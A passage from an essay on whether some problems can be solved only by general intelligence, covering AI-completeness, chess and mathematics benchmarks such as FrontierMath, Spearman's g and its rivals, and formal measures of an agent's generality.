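People also fail at tasks for reasons unrelated to secrets. Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, lists things that narrow AI systems have done and people apparently can't learn to do unaided, such as working out a password from the sound of typing or judging from a picture of the retina whether somebody smokes. He also quotes a thought experiment by Yann LeCun about the roughly one million nerve fibres that run from each eye to the brain. If a surgeon reconnected them in a random order, even in infancy, LeCun thinks the patient would never learn to see as well as other people.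 All the information would still reach the brain, but the visual cortex depends on neighbouring fibres representing neighbouring points. A learning system without that built-in assumption could learn from the scrambled picture as easily as from the original.

Yampolskiy calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn, and concludes that humans are not general intelligences. Humans clearly fail that standard, but the claim that only general intelligence solves a problem doesn't require perfect generality.

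No agent can solve every problem, because there are problems that no algorithm can solve. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), considers the proposal that a generally intelligent agent is one that can solve any problem in a sufficiently broad class. If the class has no restrictions, it includes these unsolvable problems.

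The proof starts by assuming that a checking program always gives the right answer. A programmer could then write a second program that runs the checker on the second program's own code. This second program runs forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will run forever. Either way the prediction is wrong, so no such checker can exist, even with more training data or a faster computer.

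One can avoid this result, which makes the definition impossible to satisfy, by restricting the class to problems that some agent can solve. Majumdar argues that the definition is then empty, because the agent is general only relative to the chosen class, and calling it a universal problem solver just renames its competence in a limited domain.

The impossibility result is sound, but it rules out only a guarantee of success on every case. Programmers still often prove that a particular program stops. The result also applies only to agents that follow algorithms, and Descartes would have denied that human reason works that way. Anybody who uses the result to show that people can't be universal problem solvers is assuming, against Descartes, that human reason follows an algorithm.

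Generality depends on a class of tasks, but that doesn't make it an empty notion. The strength of a bridge also depends on the loads it has to carry, and engineers deal with this by stating the load. Some classes of tasks are far wider than others, so it is informative to say that an agent can handle a class that includes repairing an engine, settling a quarrel and learning a language. Majumdar's own definition makes generality relative to a family of tasks, the frequency of each task, a way to score performance and a budget of resources, which is close to what the "only" claim requires.

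Majumdar also argues that an arbitrarily small change in how often tasks occur can make an agent stop counting as general. Suppose an agent must succeed on at least 99% of tasks to qualify and succeeds on exactly 99%. If hard tasks become slightly more common, its success rate may drop to 98.9%, and it no longer qualifies even though it can do everything it could before. At least in such a case, the sharp threshold causes the fragility, which is a good reason to report how widely an agent succeeds and not only whether it passes.

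### A defensible version of the claim

With these corrections, the strongest defensible wording of the "only" claim is as follows:

> Some clearly described classes of problems can be solved reliably only by a solver with general intelligence. This holds when the solver is fixed before the problem is chosen and works within stated limits on time, attempts, memory and foreknowledge.

The solver may be a person, a program, an organisation or a process such as natural selection. Anyone who helps after the problem arrives counts as part of the solver.

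One possible class of problems is unforeseen faults in a spacecraft on its way to Mars. The engineers might have two weeks before the batteries run out, ordinary computers, and a single craft that a wrong command could destroy. A stored response is unlikely to help, and blind trial and error would probably wreck the craft before it fixed the fault. The engineers may have to study an unfamiliar material, build a replica of the broken part, or persuade an observatory to lend them a telescope, and they can't tell in advance which they will need to do.

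The class of problems must not be so wide that the claim becomes true by definition. If it consists of reaching all sorts of goals in all sorts of unfamiliar situations, reliable success is general intelligence by definition. Chollet's exception, a task that consists of acquiring skills across a broad range of other tasks, comes close to this. Unforeseen spacecraft faults are a better choice because describing them doesn't require mentioning general intelligence, and a narrow solution is at least conceivable.

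For the same reason, the claim remains a conjecture about any such class. The arguments against tables and blind search do not rule out a compact specialist method, like the ones that were enough for chess. A program that could reliably diagnose and repair unforeseen spacecraft faults within those limits, but could do nothing else, would disprove the claim for that class.

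## Problems once thought to need general intelligence

In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Others have said the same about understanding language, seeing, and doing mathematical research. Each prediction identifies a class of problems that only general intelligence could supposedly solve, and machines have since solved some of them. AI researchers have also tried to define such problems exactly, using the theory of computation.

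### AI-completeness

A problem is AI-complete if it is as hard as building a generally intelligent machine. Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012), credits Fanya Montalvo with proposing the term in the 1980s. In 1991 the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, called such problems "just too hard" and gave two examples: seeing as well as a person, and understanding and speaking a language as well as a person.

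The term is modeled on "NP-complete", from the study of how long computations take. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Suppose a host wants to find 50 guests who all know one another. Anyone can check a proposed group by looking up its 1,225 pairs, but no known method quickly finds such groups for every guest list and group size.

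A reduction translates one problem into another, so that a solution to the translation also solves the original. For example, another host wants 50 guests who are all strangers to one another. He can swap acquaintances and strangers on his list, then give the new list to a program that looks for groups of 50 mutual acquaintances. Any group it finds will all be strangers on the original list. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every problem in NP reduces to it quickly. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore lead to fast methods for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists.

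Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, adapted this theory to AI by including a person in the computation. Their human-assisted Turing machine is an ordinary program that can ask a person questions. In the simplest version, the person answers certain kinds of question correctly in a single step. In other versions, which Yampolskiy describes, the person takes longer to answer longer questions, is right only with some probability, or does better when paid. The difficulty of a problem then includes both the machine's work and the person's. In the volunteer project Distributed Proofreaders, for example, software converts scanned books to text and people correct its mistakes.

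Yampolskiy replaces the single person with a "human oracle", an imaginary function that can answer any question that any human mind could answer. He calls a problem AI-complete if the oracle can solve it and if every other problem the oracle can solve reduces to it in polynomial time. He argues that the Turing test is AI-complete because the judge can pose any problem as a question. Chess is not AI-complete, because a chessboard can hold only a little information and nobody can write a request for medical advice as a chess position.

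Neither theory shows that a problem needs general intelligence. Shahaf and Amir's model measures how much human work a problem takes with a given method. If somebody writes better software for reading old print, proofreaders do a smaller share of the work, although the problem is the same.

Yampolskiy's reductions show that a solver for one problem could help to solve others, but they don't show what kind of thing the solver has to be. The Turing test is AI-complete on his definition because the judge can pose any of the other problems as a question. Succeeding at everything people can do is general intelligence more or less by definition, so this result doesn't show whether any narrower problem requires it. His proof also has a gap, because a machine only has to reply as a person would to pass the test. If the judge asks for a proof of a difficult theorem, most people would say they can't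 give one, and a machine that says the same can pass without proving anything.

Yampolskiy says that animals understand natural scenes as well as people do. If he is right, finding a path through a forest doesn't need general intelligence, and the Jargon File's claim that vision needs it is plausible only for scenes that require wider knowledge, such as a street where a police officer is waving at a lorry driver.

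In an online discussion of the term, McCarthy (2007), in *AI-completeness*, called it a worthwhile notion even though nobody had proved that any problem was AI-complete. Chow (2007), the mathematician who began the discussion, proposed a looser definition in *AI-completeness*. He counts a problem as AI-complete if the methods used to build a solver for it could also produce a solver for any other problem that requires intelligence. The solver itself may be narrow. Noughts and crosses fails this test because knowing how to program it does not show how to program a mathematician. Chow suggested that producing "first-rate, original mathematics" might be AI-complete, and conjectured that no two-player strategy game that people can follow is AI-complete. His definition has an advantage over the formal ones because people can observe whether a method carries over to other problems.

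### Chess, quiz questions and pronouns

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence. Davis quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. It imagines a chess program that is bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million positions a second but could not hold a conversation, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½ to 2½.

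Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, wrote his review after an earlier match, which Kasparov won. He pointed out that Deep Blue couldn't answer basic questions about chess, such as whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. But he thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak. This ability was not enough in the 1997 match. Davis had allowed for that possibility, and maintained that a reasoner who can think abstractly is still far more creative and adaptable than one who can't. He is probably right, and that is a reason to value general intelligence, but it doesn't show that chess requires it.

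Davis already found Hofstadter's view of chess far-fetched in 1979. By 2007 Chow doubted that anybody would defend it. He recommended Go as a better candidate because the best Go programs were still very weak, but he didn't expect Go to be AI-complete either. AlphaGo beat one of the world's strongest players in 2016, but it couldn't do mathematics or hold a conversation.

Understanding language seemed more likely to need general intelligence. Yampolskiy quotes an argument from a 1992 encyclopaedia of AI that a complete language system would need encyclopaedic knowledge and so would be a complete intelligent system. In 2011 IBM's Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whose clues are full of puns and allusions. Watson searched a large store of text for possible answers, scored each one with many separate programs, and combined the scores statistically. It was good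 at this and little else, and it answered "Toronto" when asked for a city in the category "U.S. Cities".

Yampolskiy wrote in 2012 that machines like Watson could already handle questions that stand alone, and that question answering is AI-complete only when a question may depend on earlier ones. The distinction is reasonable, because someone who asks about Peru and then says "What about its neighbours?" expects the listener to know that "its" refers to Peru. Quizzes are a small part of language, so Watson's success refuted a claim about quizzes but not the encyclopaedia's claim.

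The computer scientist Hector Levesque, who imagined the man adding numbers from a book, proposed a test meant to rule out tricks, which he, Davis and Leora Morgenstern described in a 2012 paper. The test uses pairs of sentences named after Terry Winograd, who devised the first example. In one sentence of that pair, councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, and "they" refers to the councillors. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" refers to the demonstrators. People see this at once because they know what councillors and demonstrators are likely to want. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern chose sentences for which a large collection of English text might not help much in finding the answer.

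*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), by Vid Kocijan and others, reports that by 2019 several systems had passed 90% accuracy on the challenge. They were language models trained on large collections of text and then fine-tuned for this kind of question. Few people would have called them generally intelligent, since they needed separate fine-tuning for many other tasks and wrote poor answers to open questions.

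The systems that solved the Winograd Schema Challenge may have used shortcuts. Roitblat (2025) suggests in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that "fear" might occur more often near "councilmen" in ordinary text. He has the same worry about WinoGrande, a later and larger version of the test, on which ten models had scored above 85%. Whether a system used a shortcut or real understanding is crucial to a claim that it has common sense. It matters less to the claim that only general intelligence can solve these problems, because a system that used a shortcut to work out what a pronoun refers to still got the right answer. But it might not succeed on new sentences of the same kind.

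### Research-level mathematics

Systems that can do a much wider range of tasks have solved more recent candidates. In 2012 Yampolskiy classed writing programs from descriptions in ordinary language as at least as hard as the AI-complete problems, and wrote that no program could do it outside strictly restricted domains. General-purpose language models now do it routinely, though less reliably on long projects.

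Mathematics offers a better record because its answers are easier to check. FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred original problems written by mathematicians, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* says the problems in this tier can take experts weeks. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model may reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number or a formula.

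| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | original | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | original | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | corrected | about 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | corrected | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | corrected | 98% |

The 38% comes from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the next two figures from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, and the last from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 43, so scores from before and after the change aren't strictly comparable. In September Astra solved the last problem that no AI model had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese news report *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (量子位, 2026) describes.

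OpenAI paid for the benchmark and could see 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions. There is no sign that this helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of those problems and 55% of the ones Epoch had withheld. That comparison doesn't cover Astra.

Besides mathematics, OpenAI presents Astra filling in tax forms, laying out circuit boards and formatting legal documents. Its abilities are somewhat uneven. Barry and Lee (2026) report in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it has the highest mathematics score on record, 170 on Epoch's index, but trails Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167.

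People disagree about whether this amounts to general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* discusses an article whose authors think the machines Turing envisioned have arrived, and who answer objections such as the claim that language models lack agency. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers warn Astra's record scores depend on heavily optimised prompts. Even on the sceptics' view, Astra can handle a far wider range of problems than Deep Blue could.

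Somebody already knew the answer to every Tier 4 problem, so Tier 4 still isn't quite what Chow had in mind. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) therefore used 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom chose those he considered hardest and most interesting, and a model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Five models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300 per attempt. Astra resolved two conjectures, and the other models resolved none. In further attempts, which brought the total cost above $220,000, Astra resolved three more.

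One of the three problems dates from 1931, when Erdős considered sets of whole numbers in which every selection adds up to a different total. One such set is 1, 2, 4 and 8. Another is 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is slightly smaller. Powers of two always give such a set of *n* numbers with no member larger than 2^(*n*−1). Erdős conjectured that the largest member could never be smaller than this by more than some fixed factor, however many numbers the set had. Astra disproved this with a construction that beats any fixed factor when *n* is large enough.

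By Chow's standard, mathematics has held up better than chess as a candidate for a problem that needs general intelligence. The methods behind Deep Blue led to little outside games, while those that produced a system for solving research problems also produced systems that do office work and write programs. But 63 of the 68 conjectures remain open, so it is too early to say that machines have mastered first-rate mathematics.

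### Problems without a clear goal

Chess games and conjectures have a known starting point, a set of permitted moves, a clear goal and a definite test of success. Herbert Simon called such problems well structured. Designing a house is ill structured, because the client may not know what she wants until she sees a plan, and nobody can list every possible design. Perhaps only ill-structured problems need general intelligence.

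In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), Simon argued that ill-structured problems need no new kind of mental process. In his example, an architect begins with a few requirements and a rough idea of a house. He remembers that a house needs heating, then recalls the types of heating system and the limits each puts on the floor plan. At any moment he works on a small, fairly well-structured problem, and he draws the next one from memory. Simon thought a program with a large enough memory could work the same way. He also thought that chess is less well structured than it looks, because no player can examine every line of play and each must decide what to consider.

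Simon's argument makes the boundary between the two kinds of problem look blurred, but it relies heavily on memory supplying the right consideration at the right time. An architect who never thinks of heating will solve all his small problems and still design a bad house. Something has to select what is relevant, which is the difficulty Wheeler raised about Descartes's machines.

Roitblat's objection that people do much of the work for AI models applies here, because somebody usually turns an ill-structured problem into a well-structured one first. In a Bongard problem, for example, the solver sees six drawings on the left and six on the right and has to say what distinguishes the two groups. The answer might be that the shapes on the left are convex, or that they contain a smaller shape, and nobody can list every possibility in advance. In 2018 a programmer, Sergii Kharagorgiev, trained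 a neural network on a million images built from 24 kinds of shape. He then changed the task so that the network only had to match two new drawings to the two groups, and it did passably well. Roitblat credits Kharagorgiev with most of the intelligence, because he had turned an open question into a multiple-choice one.

Roitblat also discusses insight problems, which people solve by finding a new way to look at them. Suppose somebody cuts two opposite corners off a chessboard. Can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares, if each domino covers two neighbouring squares? They can't, because every domino covers one square of each colour. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Someone who didn't notice this could try arrangements for years, since there are more than 12 million ways to cover even the full board. The colour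 argument also works for a board of any even size, while trying every arrangement settles only one size at a time.

Roitblat holds that no step-by-step procedure produces such insights in general. He wrote in 2025 that a model can repeat insights it has read about but couldn't solve an insight problem to which nobody knows the answer. Simon had a different view of insight. In 1990 he and Craig Kaplan gave versions of the domino puzzle to people, who solved it fastest when alternate squares were labelled "bread" and "butter", which drew attention to the pairing. This suggests that insight comes from ordinary search, in which the solver looks for a better description of the problem instead of another arrangement of dominoes.

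The Erdős results count against Roitblat's prediction, because Astra resolved conjectures that specialists had failed to resolve for decades. They don't refute it completely. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a solution to an open problem may only recombine known ideas, and that experts need time to judge how new it is. The results are also consistent with his point about structure, because the problems Astra received were well structured, though extremely hard. Bloom chose the conjectures, people and software stated them in Lean, and a checker decided whether each proof was correct.

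### How to read the record

Skeptics can cite these cases as evidence against the claim that some problems can be solved only by agents with general intelligence. People said that chess needed general intelligence, but a chess machine won. Statistical methods also solved pronoun puzzles that were designed to defeat them. On this view, the next candidate will probably be solved without general intelligence too.

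Narrow systems have solved some classes of problems once thought to need general intelligence. This is a good argument that those classes do not need it, and chess, for example, does not. It is a weaker argument about other classes, because a list of solved problems leaves out the unsolved ones, and writers remember the predictions that failed most spectacularly.

A defender of the claim that some problems require general intelligence can reply that fairly general systems solved the most recent ones. If the model that settled a conjecture of Erdős's can also write software and fill in tax forms, its success doesn't count against the claim, but it doesn't support it either, because a narrower system might also have been able to settle the conjecture.

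General models may have reached research mathematics first because it draws on so many kinds of knowledge, or because companies spend most of their money on general models. A system that could do only research mathematics would help tell these explanations apart. If it matched Astra on the 68 conjectures, that would show that research mathematics, like chess, doesn't need general intelligence. If well-funded attempts to build one kept failing while general models improved, that would give some support to the claim that only agents with general intelligence can solve some problems.

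The record therefore refutes the claim for several classes of problems and leaves it open for the hardest ones. It contains no class for which anyone has shown the claim to be true.

### The AI effect

Once a machine can do a task, people often decide that it never needed intelligence, a habit known as the AI effect. *Gödel, Escher, Bach* describes it and credits the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the remark that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet.

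In 2003, Luis von Ahn and colleagues, who worked on the distorted-letter puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors, defined an AI problem as hard if no current program solved it and AI researchers agreed that a solution was hard to find. Under this definition, a problem stops being hard as soon as a program solves it. Yampolskiy observes that the definition also makes difficulty a matter of consensus.

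Relabelling a problem as one that doesn't need general intelligence is sometimes justified. Before 1997 a reasonable person could believe that strong chess required broad understanding, and Deep Blue provided evidence that it didn't. Roitblat defends such revisions against the charge of moving the goalposts, because success on a task doesn't reveal the method behind it. He compares inferring general intelligence from a correct answer to inferring who took the biscuits from an empty jar. The inference would be valid only if nothing else could have produced the answer, which is what someone asserts by saying that only agents with general intelligence can solve the problem.

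The claim that a class of problems needs general intelligence cannot be refuted if its defenders respond to each solved class by saying the claim was really about the next one. Enthusiasts can make the opposite mistake and treat a high score as proof of general intelligence because the test was supposed to require it. Live Science reports that at Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on it as the model with which artificial general intelligence arrived. Naming the class of problems and stating what a success would mean, before anyone attempts it, avoids both mistakes.

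### A present candidate

Open-ended research is now a more promising candidate for needing general intelligence than any fixed list of problems. A researcher has to find a question worth asking, choose a method, notice when the question was bad, and decide when the work is finished. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their benchmark measures solving problems, not finding them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, discovering the statement of a crucial lemma (a smaller result used in a larger proof) is often much harder than proving it.

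Recent successes in mathematics have mostly begun with a question a person chose. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that the model had produced new results on ten open problems. thezvi remarks in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the barrier is often just asking the right question and letting the model work on it. Two earlier models have since solved one of the ten when people posed it in an ordinary chat. An OpenAI researcher said the company had tried other major problems without success.

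Mathematicians increasingly work with such models. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. In most cases a mathematician and a model presumably worked together, so these figures can't show what AI does alone. Better evidence of that is METR's test in which models designed evaluations of AI systems but produced no useful result.

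Current models' weakness at choosing questions doesn't show that they lack general intelligence. They might need only more practice, and may improve quickly. To keep the claim from being true by definition, the class of problems should be research in a single field, such as graph theory. The solver would have a year and a fixed budget to pose questions that specialists hadn't asked, and to answer them well enough that the specialists built on the answers.

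## Whether general intelligence is one ability or many

Pupils who are good at arithmetic tend to have large vocabularies and to quickly find the missing piece of a visual pattern. Lessons in one of these skills seem to do little for the others, so practice alone doesn't obviously explain the correlation. Perhaps all three depend on a single ability. If so, that ability might be general intelligence, and a list of tools and skills would leave out the most important thing.

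### Spearman's inference

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's marks in subjects such as classics and mathematics with their ability to tell musical notes apart. All the correlations were positive, and psychologists have since found the same for almost any set of mental tests. For example, Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) gives a correlation of 0.72 between the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American university entrance test.

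Spearman treated each test score as the sum of a general part, which every test shares, and a part specific to that test. He called the general part g. If this is right, the correlation between two tests is the product of their correlations with g. A vocabulary test that correlates 0.8 with g and an arithmetic test that correlates 0.7 with it should correlate 0.56 with each other. It also follows that for any four tests, r₁₂ × r₃₄ should equal r₁₃ × r₂₄, where r₁₂ is the correlation between tests 1 and 2. Spearman's data roughly fitted this pattern.

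A single general factor, g, fit larger sets of data less well, because similar tests have more in common than g can explain. Psychologists therefore added narrower factors, such as verbal and spatial ability, and kept g as the largest. According to the statistician Cosma Shalizi's *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), g typically accounts for between a quarter and two-thirds of the variation in scores on intelligence tests.

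g is not in doubt as a summary of test scores, because whenever all the correlations in a set of tests are positive, there must mathematically be a general factor that correlates positively with every test. Spearman went further and inferred that one thing in the mind causes these correlations.

### Thomson's random elements

Another British psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, showed that many independent causes could produce the same pattern. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 small elements, and a person's strength in one says nothing about her strength in any other. One test draws at random on 500 of the elements and another on 400, and the score on each test is the sum of the strengths it uses. On average, the two tests share 0.5 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 200 elements. If every element varies equally from person to person, the expected correlation between the tests is:

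200 ÷ √(500 × 400) ≈ 0.45

The size of the pool cancels out, leaving a correlation of √(0.5 × 0.4), or about 0.45. People who do well on one test therefore tend to do well on the other, although the model contains no general ability.

This formula also reproduces the pattern that Spearman took as evidence for g, because √(0.5 × 0.4) equals √0.5 × √0.4. A psychologist who believed in g would conclude that the first test correlates 0.71 with it and the second 0.63. Shalizi simulated a variant in which 1,000 imaginary people took 11 tests that drew on 2,766 independent abilities. A single factor accounted for 48% of the variation in their scores, and the data passed a standard statistical test for having only one factor. Over a thousand repetitions with new random choices, a single factor accounted for 29% of the variation on average.

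In *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability*, Thomson (1951) accepted g as a mathematical quantity but warned that correlations alone could not distinguish a real g from an imitation. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) revived his bonds model in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*. A later paper, *Measuring mental capacity*, concludes that the bonds model and the g model are statistically indistinguishable, though they imply very different views of how the brain works.

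Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that Thomson merely cut g into pieces. He argues that any element can contribute to any test, so each is already a small general ability, and the share of elements that a test uses is its relation to g under another name. He is right about the arithmetic, since the sum of all 1,000 elements would correlate 0.71 with the first test, just as g would. But the theories still differ, because raising a single common cause would improve every score, whereas strengthening one of Thomson's elements would improve scores only on the tests that use it.

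Tredoux's other objection is more serious for Thomson's model as a description of thinking. The model adds up independent elements, which suits a task whose parts a person can do in parallel. But in a hard problem, some steps depend on others, so something has to divide up the work, order the steps and combine the results. Tredoux argues that an explanation of general intelligence must include this coordination, which Thomson's model leaves out.

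### Bottlenecks and mutual help

In their process overlap theory (2016), Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway keep the idea that tests share processes but reject the idea that they share them at random. Nearly all tests use executive processes, such as holding several things in mind, ignoring distractions and keeping track of a goal, while only some use verbal or spatial processes. The executive processes also act as a bottleneck. Suppose a puzzle requires a person to remember some rules, which she manages half the time, and then to rotate a shape in her head, which she gets right 90% of the time. If the two are independent, she solves the puzzle 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of the time. Perfect rotation would raise this only to 50%, while perfect memory would raise it to 90%.

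Mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, explains the correlations by how abilities grow. A child who knows many words can follow explanations that teach her to reason, and reasoning helps her guess the meanings of new words. In a simple version with two abilities, each would reach its own limit, K₁ or K₂, if it developed alone. Each also gains a fraction *m* of the other's level, so their final levels are:

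x₁ = K₁ + m·x₂
x₂ = K₂ + m·x₁

If the limits vary independently and by equal amounts from person to person, the final levels have a correlation of 2*m* ÷ (1 + *m*²). When *m* is 0.25, the correlation is 0.47, slightly higher than in the example of Thomson's model. The two abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because each one improves the other.

The four theories predict different effects from improving one thing in a person's mind:

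| Theory | What improves | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's g | The common cause | Every score rises |
| Thomson's sampling | One element | Scores rise slightly on the tests that use it |
| Process overlap | An executive process | Most scores rise, especially where that process was the bottleneck |
| Mutualism | One ability | Its own tests improve first, and others later |

The evidence does not clearly favour any one theory. Process overlap theory fits the finding that measures of working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time, correlate well with g. It also predicts that test scores correlate more strongly among people with low scores, because a weak executive process lowers their scores on every test. Many studies have found this pattern, but psychologists dispute how much of it comes from the way the tests are built.

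In favour of mutualism, Rogier Kievit and colleagues reported in 2017 that young people with larger vocabularies later gained more in reasoning, and that better reasoners gained more in vocabulary. Mutualism also suggests that g should be weak in small children and grow stronger as they develop, but Gilles Gignac found in 2014 that it was about as strong in toddlers as in adults. The zero average for far transfer is another difficulty, since under mutualism a gain in working memory ought to spread to other abilities. A defender could reply that a few weeks of training is too short, or that the training improves scores on the practised task without improving memory itself.

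### What differences between people leave out

Even if we knew what explains g, we would not know from that what one person's intelligence consists of, because an ability that everyone has to the same degree contributes nothing to g, however much they depend on it. If everyone had exactly the same abilities as one competent engineer, their test scores would differ only by luck. The correlations between tests would disappear, and g with them, even though everyone could still do whatever the engineer can do.

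Conversely, a single source of differences need not be a single ability. Childhood illness might damage many separate abilities at once, good schooling might improve many of them, and a person's effort on the day of the test may raise all her scores. Shalizi found something similar when he reduced ten measurements of various car models to two factors, the first of which was roughly size. Big cars tend to have more powerful engines, more seats and higher prices, but size is not one of a car's parts.

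Brain injuries provide better evidence about the parts of a single mind. A patient may lose the ability to recognise faces or to form new memories while keeping most other abilities. Such cases show that the mind has separable parts, but not that these parts are tools or skills, or that nothing coordinates them.

### A general factor in AI models

Researchers have applied Spearman's method to AI models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 language models on 10 benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites an earlier study by David Ilić and Gignac that put the figure at 65.6%. Both figures are higher than most of those for people.

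The benchmarks are not interchangeable, however. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that one factor fitted six benchmarks reasonably well, but only after allowing for some further links between them. For example, a test of school mathematics and a broad test of knowledge shared variation that the factor did not explain, probably because the knowledge test also contains mathematical questions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a programming benchmark and a difficult test of knowledge. That figure may rest on as few as five models, the minimum the analysis required for each pair of benchmarks.

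Differences in model size alone could produce a strong general factor. Suppose half the models in a sample are small and average 20 points in both mathematics and history, while the other half are large and average 80 in both. Within each half, scores in the two subjects are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 10. Across the whole sample, the correlation between the subjects is 0.9. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters tended to score higher on the general factor, although the benefit diminished as models grew.

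Training data could have a similar effect. Most language models learn from much the same public text, and developers have adapted many of them from a few shared originals, so hundreds of models are not hundreds of independent observations. If a company trains its next model on more text about every subject, several scores are also likely to improve together. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) attributes the factor to training data, the design of the models and the way they handle text. It presents this as a theorem, but lists the influences without measuring them. Comparing models of the same size trained on different mixtures of text would be more informative.

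The common improvement across tasks can still be real. Astral Codex Ten argues that larger networks with more training data do better at a very wide range of tasks, and that this approach has worked better than programming expert knowledge into machines by hand. Size and data may therefore be common causes of the improvement. But a larger network could have gained one more powerful way of reasoning or thousands of additional skills, and either would raise its scores on most benchmarks.

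### Measuring generality

A general factor describes a group of people or models. To say how general a single agent is, one needs a different measure. Legg and Hutter, whose definition of intelligence mentions goals in a wide range of environments, turned it into a formula in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its intelligence. Each μ is an environment that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, and E is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Σ means adding up the results.

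Simple environments count for much more than complicated ones, because each additional bit in an environment's program halves its weight. An agent that earns the full reward in one environment whose program is three bits long gains 1/8, or 0.125. An agent that earns the full reward in 100 environments whose programs are ten bits long gains 100/1,024, or about 0.098, so it scores lower despite succeeding in a hundred times as many environments.

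No general procedure can calculate K, so researchers can only estimate the score. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, a chess environment has a very short program and a large weight. Jan Leike and Hutter concluded in 2015 that intelligence as the formula measures it is entirely subjective, because the ranking of agents depends on the language chosen.

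*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that researchers can measure how generally a model performs without assuming a hidden trait called intelligence. The paper draws on a measure introduced in 2021 by José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues that separates generality from capability. The measure starts from a curve showing an agent's success rate at each level of difficulty. Capability, C, is the area under the curve. If M is the area after multiplying each success rate by its difficulty, the spread is S = √(2M − C²), and generality is 1 ÷ S.

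Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. Three agents can have the same capability and still differ greatly in generality:

| Agent | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Solves half of the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Solves only the tasks above difficulty 5 | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

The most general agent solves every problem up to some level of difficulty, while a specialist fails some problems that are easier than others it solves. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested people and programs on continuing a series of letters, two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet solved some hard series but failed easy ones with other patterns. These programs had high capability but were less general than most of the people. In another test, 496 people solved mazes. No single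 factor explained more than about 12% of the variation in their results, yet some individuals were very general. A person can therefore be very general even in a group that shows hardly any g.

An agent's measured generality depends on the formula. Dhar and colleagues use a different one, which measures spread around the average difficulty of the tasks an agent solves. It gives the same generality to an agent that solves only the easiest tenth of the difficulty range and one that solves only the hardest tenth. The original formula gives them different scores, but it too depends on which tasks the researchers include and how they rate difficulty. If the tasks are all letter series, for example, someone who scores as perfectly general might still be unable to cook.

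### Whether every ranking is arbitrary

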